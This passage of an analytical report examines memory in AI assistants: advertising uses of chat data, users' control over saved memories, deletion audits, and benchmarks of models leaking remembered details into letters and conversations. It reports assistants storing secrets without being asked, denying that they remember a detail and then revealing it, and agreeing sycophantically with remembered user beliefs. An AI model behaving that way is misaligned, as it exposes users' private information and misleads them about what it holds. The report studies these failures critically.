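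Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership to show advertisements. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that they cannot opt out. In EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising*, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to intervene, arguing that the plan conflicts with the commission's 2020 order against Facebook.

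OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They appear to adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the company may use memories and recent chats to select advertisements for users who have both memory and personalised advertising switched on. Users can switch this off, but they still see advertisements matched to the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalisation starts. OpenAI's own page describes only settings for turning personalisation off, so the default may differ between places or have changed.

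OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. It says that separate systems run the advertisements and the chat model, and that advertisements do not influence answers. It also says that it does not optimise for time spent, and that it keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics, including health and politics. It describes this last limit in terms of the conversation beside which an advertisement appears, and does not explain whether a health detail from an earlier chat could help select an advertisement beside a later one about recipes.

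Google's position on advertising depends on the product. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. It may change soon. In *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, Horne (2026) reports that Google DeepMind was recruiting a director to build advertising that draws on several messages in a Gemini chat. The listing is only evidence of a plan, and it describes using context from one chat rather than memory across many.

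Connected apps are a different matter. Google's privacy policy used to rule out personalised advertisements based on Gmail, Drive or Photos. Newman, a technology journalist, called that rule clear and suggested watching whether it changed. Google changed it in October 2026. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, compares the two versions and shows that the policy now makes an exception for users who choose to share this data with Google services that support personalised advertising. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, notes that the exception does not apply by default. Ghedin counts Gemini among the services to which the exception applies, but Google's notice about Gemini chats makes Search the clearer example. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* states near the top that "your personal data in Google Photos is never used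 for ads", but explains further down that Search may use this data for ads once a user has connected Photos to Search.

Under all these policies, the company matches ads to users itself and does not hand over their conversations. This protects users, but an advertiser who pays to reach people interested in debt consolidation can still infer something about anyone who clicks. Neither Meta nor OpenAI names debt among its excluded topics, and OpenAI allows some financial firms to advertise if they meet its criteria. The tenant with $6,000 of credit card debt could therefore ask about a broken boiler and see a loan offer. Even if the advertiser had no influence on the assistant's answer, the tenant would still see the offer at a bad moment because the assistant remembered the debt.

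### Where the sides disagree

Few people on either side of the debate over memory would want the diagnosis to appear in the letter, or want an assistant to forget a user's ulcer. Much of their disagreement is about facts. For example, the argument from consent holds only if users can, in practice, see and delete what the assistant has stored.

All the models that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested revealed remembered details in the wrong setting, but the right response also depends on how often assistants do this and how often users catch it. The influence objection needs separate evidence that memory makes a system's answers more flattering or more persuasive, and that this changes what people believe or do.

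Critics also expect memory to make it harder for people to switch products. Google lets users import chats from other AI platforms into Gemini, which should make changing assistants easier. But someone attached to a companion may not regard even a complete transcript of their conversations as the same companion.

Much of the evidence comes from invented users or anonymised logs, and defenders and critics of persistent memory can interpret the same result differently depending on how far they think it applies to real people. Defenders expect better models and settings to remove most of the harm while keeping the benefits. Critics doubt that a company will limit a memory feature it profits from, or that a model can reliably judge which of a person's secrets belong in which conversation.

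## Do users control what is remembered?

The argument from consent depends on how much control users have in practice. Researchers have used donated ChatGPT histories to study who decides what is saved to memory, and accounts for invented users to test what people can see and delete. Interviews suggest that some users wouldn't think to check what is saved.

### What people think an assistant keeps

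For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. (A "RAG-based" memory looks up stored text and adds it to the model's input.) A substantial group believed that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Others thought ChatGPT remembers people by training on what they type, and one of them worried about that data going into the model from the start. Participants with technical experience were often closer to the truth. One described a system that picks out points worth remembering and stores them separately. Several admitted they had no clear idea, and even an AI researcher in the group had never used the feature.

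These beliefs affect how people behave. Someone who thinks that closing a chat erases it may mention a diagnosis freely and never open the memory settings, while a person who thinks the model has already absorbed the diagnosis may see no point in deleting it. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another knew how to delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database.

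The participants were between 19 and 27 and mostly university students, so the interviews cannot show how common each belief is among users in general. The findings may also be out of date. Participants mentioned using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the belief that memory ends with the conversation was correct for ChatGPT until 2024. Still, if educated young people who regularly use these products misunderstand memory, most other users probably don't understand it well either.

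### Who decides what to save

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users obtained their data from OpenAI through their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then donated it. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. The files recorded each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could match every memory to the message just before it.

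They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed a message in which they found a request of this kind.

A keyword search can miss requests and count messages that aren't requests. It correctly counts "Remember that I work nights" but misses "From now on, keep your answers short", which contains none of the words the researchers list, although the user plainly wants the instruction to last. It wrongly counts "How can I save money?" because "save" is on the list. The listed words are all English, while 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed requests in German or Italian. Still, it would have to have missed a huge number for requests to be the main source of memories.

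Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a looser search for users' requests to save a memory. Their data came from the same donation project in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used to study health advice. After dropping the least active donors, they had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people, 766 of whom had saved memories. They looked for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors. They still found no request behind 95.36% of 7,051 memory records.

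In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 12,112 memories and found signs that the user had requested them in only 0.6%. These memories also came from 766 donors to the same project, almost certainly the same people, so the finding is not independent confirmation. The totals probably differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped the memories from each conversation into one record. The share of requested memories differs nearly eightfold between the two analyses, so the exact figure depends heavily on the method, but it is small in both.

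Products other than ChatGPT also save details without being asked. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, all five products stored at least 31% of the details that fictional users mentioned without asking for them to be kept. Claude and Copilot stored more from pasted documents that contained words such as "remember". Claude kept half of the identifying details in these documents, such as email addresses and phone numbers, compared with none after ordinary conversations. If a user pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a summary, an instruction that the colleague wrote to somebody else may therefore cause the assistant to save details from the email.

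### Why "not requested" does not mean "unwanted"

The tenant who mentioned being vegetarian in May may be pleased to get vegetarian suggestions in June without having asked ChatGPT to remember anything, but dismayed to learn that it also saved the diagnosis of depression. Both memories would be among the 96%.

The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had both reactions. One liked not having to re-enter everything for a large assignment, and another thought an assistant with a memory would feel like somebody who knows you. A third wanted each request handled independently. To find out how many memories are unwanted, researchers would have to show people their own memories and ask which they would keep. None of the three analyses of donated histories did this.

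OpenAI's help page, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, said that ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". Their finding shows that saving without a request had become the norm rather than the exception, but it does not show that OpenAI broke this policy.

Users can object to a memory they didn't ask for only after they notice it. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tells users when it adds or updates a saved memory. When Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves, the notice did not always appear. They do not say how often it was missing, and the donated histories could not show whether donors had seen one. If notices are unreliable, users have to check the memory page regularly, which few will do if they believe that memory ends with the conversation.

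### What the notes contain

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents of each memory. It found personal data, as defined by the GDPR, in 28% of them, and data that the law specially protects, such as health, religion or political opinions, in 7%. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

Seven per cent is about 144 memories. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned specially protected data, about 60 of these memories would have had no detected request. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Thirty-five per cent of participants had at least one memory about health.

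The 7% and the audit's 91% measure different things. The 7% is the share of ChatGPT's notes that concern health, which is low because most of what people tell ChatGPT has nothing to do with health. The 91% is the share of health details that ChatGPT kept once a user had mentioned them, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to mention a diagnosis.

Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in making career decisions. But this does not mean that half of ChatGPT's memories were that intimate, because their definition covers anything about what a person believes, feels, intends, wants or prefers. A note that somebody likes short answers would qualify, and 73% of the psychological memories fell under wants and preferences.

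Garimella found that about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. The exceptions included the username and password for a student's database, and lists of psychiatric drugs with doses. A further 703 memories, belonging to 205 users, identified other people, for example by recording children's names and ages or the behaviour of former partners. GPT-5 assigned the labels in an analysis that took a few hours, and Garimella warns that they may not be fully correct. But a database password is easy to recognise, and a student who wanted help with homework probably did not want ChatGPT to keep it.

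Control also depends on whether the memories are accurate, since people can hardly manage a description of themselves that they would not recognise. Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they studied were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this by word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in a comparison text. Overlap was 47% when they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, and 84% when they added the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier memories. Some of this increase is automatic, because a longer text is likely to share more common words with the memory. Including earlier memories also means that if ChatGPT had already saved a mistake, a later memory repeating it could look well grounded.

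A second check, which avoids the problem of common words, used GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. On this evidence, ChatGPT usually recorded what people told it, but a user with 30 memories might still have two or three with weak or no support.

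### From symptoms to lasting traits

A memory that was accurate when ChatGPT saved it can be misleading a month later. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing health complaints into permanent traits. In one example, a question about feeling ill became a note that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. (The researchers changed identifying details to protect donors.) The cough might clear up in a week, but saved memories did not update themselves, so ChatGPT could go on treating the user as if they were still ill.

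The examples make this plausible, but the researchers did not count how often it happened. Among conversations with health information, 16% were mainly about symptoms, compared with 4% of memory records with health information. ChatGPT may have recorded symptoms as traits, or it may have left most symptoms out. The researchers could still test these explanations by counting how often ChatGPT recorded a temporary problem as a permanent one, because their data paired each memory with the message before it.

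Zaman and Hoque also say that memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information, such as the name of a user's clinic or a stigmatised condition. Their figures don't support this. The language model they used to rate privacy risk put 3.63% of memory records and 3.62% of conversations in the two highest categories.

Their estimate that 41% of memory records contained health information is probably too high as well. Most of those records contained only details such as age, sex or occupation, which the model counted as background to a health question. The same model gave 82% of all records the lowest risk score, the score it was instructed to give text that was general or contained no personal health information. By these scores, only about 18% of records contained personal health information that posed any privacy risk.

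### What Dreaming changed

All three analyses counted only saved memories, not what the first version of Dreaming built in the background. The donated histories also predate the version that took over in June 2026. Zaman and Hoque report that by September, ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of individual entries. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the older list.

The exact percentages therefore describe a system that most users no longer have. The main finding probably still holds, because OpenAI promotes Dreaming as able to pick up context without explicit requests. If anything, the share of memories that users request has probably fallen. The problem of the lingering cough may have eased, however, because Dreaming is meant to revise memories over time.

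Some users relied on the control that the old list gave them. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes having used the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. A summary that the system keeps rewriting is harder to use that way.

The change also makes independent research harder. As far as Zaman and Hoque know, the files users can download from ChatGPT no longer contain memory entries. If so, researchers cannot repeat any of these analyses on the current system by asking people to donate their histories.

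### What users can see

Jarin and colleagues did not need donated histories, because they wrote the personal details themselves. The details ranged from names and bank balances to illnesses, bereavements and self-harm, and the researchers chose unusual values so that a product could not easily guess them. Each invented user revealed them over about 13 conversations while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email or planning a budget. (A separate test, in which Gemini sent emails, concerns what memory reveals to other people.)

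After deleting the chats, the researchers checked in three ways for details that remained. They read the product's memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail specifically. The table gives the results as percentages of the 83 details. The last figure for Replika is inferred from the paper's average.

| Product | On the memory page | Recalled when asked by name | Found by any of the three methods |
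|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Asking about specific details recovered an average of 21 percentage points more of them than the memory pages showed, but the gap varied widely between products. Gemini showed no stored memories, though Google has since added a page for them. Copilot had a memory page, but nothing appeared on it after ordinary conversations, even though Copilot could recall more than a third of the details. Claude had no gap on this measure, but its page showed only 21 of the 26 details that the three methods together found in its memory.

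OpenAI suggests that users ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. In the audit, this general question brought out 26 details, fewer than the 33 shown on the page. Questions about specific details recovered 59, but people can ask those only about things they remember telling ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to discover something they have forgotten or that ChatGPT inferred.

An assistant's denial that it remembers something is not reliable either. ChatGPT recalled 71.1% of the details at least once, but on average it answered 35% of the specific questions correctly. A user could ask whether it remembers a diagnosis, be told it doesn't, and get the correct diagnosis on another attempt. In one case, Copilot denied having an invented user's date of birth, then revealed it in response to a reworded prompt.

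The paper contains no replies from the five companies. OpenAI's help page partly answers the point about visibility by explaining that the memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Listing everything would make the summary long and hard to read, but people are likely to care most about sensitive details. If OpenAI considers those unsuitable for the summary, users cannot find or correct them there.

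### What remains after deletion

Several of ChatGPT's controls do less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* says that turning off saved memory does not delete what ChatGPT has already remembered.

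Jarin and colleagues tested a more thorough deletion, in which they removed all chats and all the persistent memory that each product let them delete. They waited 48 hours, then asked about every detail again. The table shows how often the products answered correctly before and after this deletion. The "before" figures come from tests run after only the chats had been deleted. The middle column covers ordinary conversations, and the last covers pasted documents with words such as "remember". The "before" figures for Replika are inferred from the paper's averages.

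| Product | Ordinary conversations: before → after | Pasted documents: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% → 13.4% | about 21% → 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% |

Deletion clearly had some effect, but ChatGPT and Replika still retained a good deal of information. ChatGPT could still report one invented user's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from parents, and Replika still revealed details about mental health and self-harm.

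### Could the products have been guessing?

A product can give a correct answer by luck. Even with unusual values, some of the 83 details had few possible answers, such as a person's sex or whether they belonged to a union. The paper doesn't describe a control that put the same questions to a new account that had never received the details. This would show how often a product is right by chance.

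The missing control matters more for some products than others. Let g be the chance that a product guesses correctly when it remembers nothing, and r the share of details it really remembers. The share of correct answers, c, is then

c = r + (1 − r)g

If g were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, ChatGPT's 26.7% would mean that it actually remembered about 23% of the details. Guessing could account for the whole result only if ChatGPT guessed correctly more than a quarter of the time, which is hard to believe for details as specific as ulcerative colitis.

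After the researchers deleted the details Copilot had received in pasted documents, it answered only 1.9% of the questions correctly, so it can't have been guessing right much more often than that. Most of the 23.8% it answered correctly after ordinary conversations must therefore have come from memory.

Claude's 0.6% is small enough that it could come from a few grading errors or lucky guesses. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and it disagreed with human annotators on about 1% of a test sample. The paper's statement that all five products leaked details after deletion is literally true, but very little evidence supports it for Claude and Gemini after ordinary conversations.

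The Replika results most need a control condition, because Replika withheld answers less often than the other products when the researchers used more indirect or pressing prompts. A companion that readily answers personal questions may also guess that its user has been anxious or depressed, and may be right fairly often. The researchers counted wrong guesses separately but could not distinguish correct guesses from memories.

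### Could the data have been waiting for deletion?

The researchers waited 48 hours because providers warn that deletion can take time, but that may have been too short. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days.

These periods don't fully justify the result. A company can keep a log without letting its assistant use it, and OpenAI says deleting a saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it for personalisation. But OpenAI does not say how long ChatGPT may keep using the information before a deletion takes full effect.

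It is also unclear which memory system the researchers were deleting from. They used free accounts in June and July 2026, when OpenAI was gradually extending the new Dreaming to free users. They describe emptying the list of saved memories, which suggests the older system. But ChatGPT had access to many details that were not on its memory page, so it was probably drawing on a background memory too. Emptying the list might not have cleared that memory, at least not within two days.

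The results for Gemini suggest that delays in deletion can matter. The researchers could not find the option to delete Gemini's memories separately, so in the final stage they deleted the chats, as they had before. Yet Gemini's rate of correct answers after ordinary conversations fell from 10.3% to zero. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that deleting a chat also deletes the related activity from the user's account. The most likely explanation is that the first deletion had not taken full effect when the researchers asked their first round of questions. If so, some of what they counted as Gemini's persistent memory was chat history that had not yet been fully deleted.

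Copilot's results are harder to explain. Deletion hardly changed its answers after ordinary conversations, but removed nearly everything after pasted documents. The delete button may have worked only on memories that Copilot listed, since its page listed nothing after ordinary conversations and 39.8% of the details after pasted documents. But Copilot also held unlisted details from the documents, and most of those disappeared too. Because the test used only two invented users, a single deletion that failed or ran late could have produced much of the difference.

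Repeating the questions after 31 days, and also asking them from a new account that had never received the details, would settle most of this for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT could no longer answer, that would suggest deletion works, but slowly, and that OpenAI explains the delay poorly. Even a slow deletion can harm someone who shares an account with a partner, deletes a diagnosis, and believes the partner can't find it two days later.

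## Do assistants reveal remembered details in the wrong setting?

Researchers measure how often assistants reveal remembered details in the wrong setting by giving language models memories about invented users and asking them to write messages to landlords, employers and doctors. The rate depends heavily on the model and on what the researchers count.

### Letters to landlords, doctors and banks

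Mireshghallah and colleagues gave each of ten invented users an average of 147 personal details, on subjects such as money, health, housing and legal trouble. Each user had about 45 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or asking a bank officer for a loan. For each task, the model received all the user's details at once, in the format ChatGPT used in September 2025, and wrote a message. On average, a task called for about seven of the details, and about 84 did not belong in the message. The researchers did not score the rest, which were open to dispute.

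The violation score covers every detail that the user should keep from at least some recipients. It is the share of these details that the model revealed to one of those recipients at least once, in any task and any of five attempts. A diagnosis revealed in ten letters counts the same as one revealed in a single letter. The completeness score is the share of the details needed for each message that the model included, averaged over the tasks.

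A useless assistant could score perfectly on either measure alone. Writing "Please call me" to everybody would cause no violations but give it a completeness of zero, and pasting its whole memory into every message would make it perfectly complete but expose everything.

| Model | Violation (five attempts) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
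| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o seems the most discreet, but it left out more than half of the information the messages needed. Qwen-3 32B's messages were about as complete as GPT-5's but exposed nearly three times as many details. So a model does not have to expose more details to write a more complete message, although none of these models did well on both measures.

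The two columns are not directly comparable because completeness is measured for an average draft and violation for the worst of more than 200 drafts for each user. GPT-5's violation figure of 25.1% therefore does not mean that a quarter of its letters revealed a detail they should have left out.

Many of the mistakes involved the right subject but the wrong detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14.3% of those the office didn't need. Other mistakes are harder to understand. In a letter negotiating a lease, a model disclosed to the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. Another message, to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus.

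The scores could be too low because the model that judged the messages counted a detail only if it appeared in full. A letter that mentioned "my treatment" without naming the illness would probably have passed. *InferPriv* (2026) addresses this gap by testing whether routine messages reveal a sensitive fact through indirect clues. The scores could also be too high, because the instructions asked for "a complete message" and told the model being tested to consider the memories when writing it, which may have encouraged it to include more.

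### How small chances add up

After one task, GPT-5 had exposed 0.1% of the details it should have withheld. After 40 tasks, it had exposed 9.6% when it wrote one draft of each message and 25.1% when it wrote five. For a user with 147 details, that is up to 14 details with one draft and up to 37 with five.

The 9.6% figure better fits someone who always sends the first draft. But people also ask for second drafts, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the model leaked different details when it answered the same request again. A tenant might check the first letter carefully, then ask for a politer version and only skim it, missing that it now mentions the antidepressant.

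A short calculation shows why rare leaks matter to people who use an assistant often. Let p be the chance that one message reveals a particular detail, and n the number of messages. The chance that the detail stays out of one message is 1 − p, and the chance that it stays out of all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it gets out at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 2% chance (p) of leaking a remembered detail, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% over five messages (1 − 0.98⁵) and 55% over 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A user who tried the assistant for a few days and sent only five messages would probably see nothing wrong.

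The formula assumes that the messages are independent and carry the same risk. This fails if some details are much more likely to leak than others. An average risk of 2% could mean that every detail has a 2% chance of appearing in each message, or that one detail in 50 appears every time and the other 49 never do. After 40 messages, about 55% of the details would have leaked in the first case, but still only 2% in the second.

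GPT-5 falls between these extremes. If every detail had been equally likely to leak and the drafts had been independent, going from one draft to five would have raised the share of details leaked from 9.6% to about 40%. It rose to 25.1%, so some details must have leaked repeatedly while others were fairly safe. A user who knew which details tended to leak could remove much of the risk by deleting a few memories.

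The tasks also differed in how many details they exposed. If each had exposed only 0.1% of the details, 40 tasks together could have exposed at most 4%. The first task was evidently one of the safer ones, so a company that tested its assistant on only one kind of letter could easily get a reassuring result.

The amount of information stored also matters. In another experiment with five of the users, the researchers kept the number of useful details constant and gradually added details that did not belong in the message. GPT-5's completeness stayed the same, but its violations rose steadily.

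### Details shown back to the user

In the test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, the model writes to somebody else. In *PersistBench*, it answers the user directly.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 500 cases, each with a question and four to 16 memories. In 200 cases, which tested cross-domain leakage, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. Another 200 tested sycophancy by pairing a question that called for a neutral answer with a memory that recorded the user's belief. In the last 100, a good answer depended on using the memory. Another model judged the answers. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times and failed the case if any of the three answers was bad.

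The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97% for sycophancy, and 16.5% in cases where memory was useful. Those cases served as a control because a model could avoid all leakage by ignoring its memories.

| Model | Failed: leakage | Failed: sycophancy | Failed: useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
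| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

Judging by the control, GPT-4o seems to have leaked little partly because it made little use of memory at all. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more often and almost never missed a useful memory, so it must have distinguished relevant memories from irrelevant ones much of the time. Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories just as reliably, but it also brought up memories in most of the cases where they didn't belong.

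The median of 53% comes from cases the researchers chose because they were likely to cause failures, so it doesn't measure how often memory spoils ordinary answers. When the researchers swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. The models therefore weren't bringing up every memory they had, but mostly failed when a memory seemed related to the question and wasn't relevant to answering it, for example because the two shared a theme. Failures were most common when a memory about education or formative experiences was paired with a question about health, where 61% of cases failed.

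If a user asks how to stay calm before an operation and the assistant brings up a teacher who humiliated them at school, the user may be upset and the advice may be worse, but nobody else learns about the teacher. If the assistant puts the same detail in a message to an employer, the user cannot take it back. The 53% from one test and the 25.1% from the other therefore measure different harms, and the 25.1% is more worrying even though it is lower.

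A draft letter falls between the two, because the user can still delete the sentence before sending it. Neither test involved real users, so they can't show how often people would notice such a sentence.

### Secrets the user never stated

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether models reveal secrets that they can infer only by combining several conversations. Such secrets could leak even if a careful user never tells the assistant anything too private at once.

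In one of the 288 cases, the assistant learns from an early conversation that a certain name refers to a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Two more conversations link the user's next payment to that name, and a fourth gives the date. Later the user asks the assistant to write to the letting office about changing a payment date. The assistant can work out that the user is repaying rent arrears through the centre, but the letting office does not need to know that to change a date.

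The researchers used other models to check that the conversations revealed the secret when taken together, but not individually. They then ran the conversations through six memory systems and had a model write the final message, instructing it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't require. They counted a case as a leak only if at least two of three messages stated the complete secret and tied it to the right person.

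Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, revealed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it had the full original conversations, and never when it had no history. Six other small and medium-sized models gave similar results, and each revealed the secret in some cases with every memory system.

Memory led to fewer leaks than the full conversations did, partly because some systems had failed to store or find all the pieces. But with a system called A-Mem, 15 of the 40 leaks came in cases where the same model did not leak the secret when given the full conversations. This may be because a short note makes a connection easier to see than a long conversation does, although chance may explain some of these cases.

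The researchers also removed the names and labels that linked separate records to the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. Leaks fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. The danger therefore came largely from the links between records, and a filter that checks each note for sensitive subjects as it is saved could let all of these notes through. Removing such links would be especially hard with memory synthesis, because its purpose is to connect what the user said at different times.

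The cases are rather like puzzles, with invented names that few people would use. The models also did poorly on the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of them by the researchers' standard. A stronger model might combine the facts more easily, but it might also be better at identifying what it shouldn't reveal.

### When two assistants talk

An assistant negotiating with a landlord's assistant could reveal something in every reply, whereas a letter gives it only one chance. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) turned the letters from Mireshghallah and colleagues' test into conversations, using 4,410 pairings of users and tasks. One model represented the user, while another played the landlord, psychiatrist or employer.

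The largest reported increase in leakage between one-turn and six-turn conversations was threefold, in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. A larger Qwen3 model leaked no more over six turns than over one, and a Llama model leaked about 1.4 times as much. Most models revealed the most in the first turn or two and less in each later turn, so with them a long conversation was not several times as risky as a short one. Changing the model that played the other party made almost no difference.

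Among the seven models that represented the user, those that passed on more of the necessary details also leaked more, and none combined high completeness with low leakage. Telling the models to complete the task no matter what raised leakage by 39%.

The researchers report that instructing assistants to respect contextual integrity reduced leakage by about 60% on average, with almost no loss of completeness. But in their breakdown of three models over six turns, the instruction cut leakage by 43% in one model and 16% in another, and the third leaked very slightly more.

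The evidence is mixed on whether models leak less when they reason before answering. In these dialogues, the reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked somewhat more than the ordinary versions. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the opposite with a different Qwen model. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two pairs of models and found that reasoning reduced leakage in one pair and increased it in the other.

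### Jokes in a formal letter

Models can also misuse memories that are not secret. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models memories of invented users who liked jokes, emojis or a nickname, then asked the models to write formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. In one message, a model told a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention".

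The ten models applied between 38.5% and 86.5% of the preferences that did not belong in the message. When asked, all ten could recall every preference. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of misuse, but it also ignored half the preferences it should have followed, such as a liking for bold type. The researchers then told four of the models to apply preferences only where appropriate.

| Model | Wrongly applied: before → after the instruction | Rightly applied: before → after |
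|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

Gemini could evidently identify a joke as inappropriate in a letter to a tax official, but by default it followed the remembered preference as if it were an order. This is encouraging because a company can quickly add an instruction to change that default.

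Instructions were less effective at protecting secrets. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to protect the user's privacy, it revealed less of everything, including the details the messages needed. Instructions likely helped less here because deciding whether a landlord needs to know a user's income takes more judgement than recognising that a joke is out of place.

### How training changes discretion

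Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want it to do. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to reveal private details in the wrong setting, even when the examples contain nothing improper.

Researchers wrote 3,000 exchanges between an office assistant and its user, each in two versions. In one version, the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative whenever they might help, and in the other it asked first. Both versions solved the user's problem equally well. The researchers trained copies of six models on each version, then tested them on situations unrelated to office work.

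The models trained on examples of taking information without asking became much worse at judging what an assistant with access to tools should share, with accuracy falling by an average of 70.2% from its starting level. Their accuracy on Mireshghallah and colleagues' test of memory fell by 15%. The models trained to ask first hardly changed, so the drop was caused by the behavior in the examples rather than by the extra training.

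Real training data had a milder effect. The researchers trained two small OpenAI models on sympathetic conversations about emotional situations, and the models' accuracy at judging what to share fell by 20% to 24%. Customer-service conversations lowered it by 17% to 19%, while school maths problems had almost no effect. Scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

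The finding about sympathetic conversations matters for companions because developers might well train them on such data. But the study included no companions. The larger drops also came from tests with tools rather than memory, and all six models were fairly old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 family.

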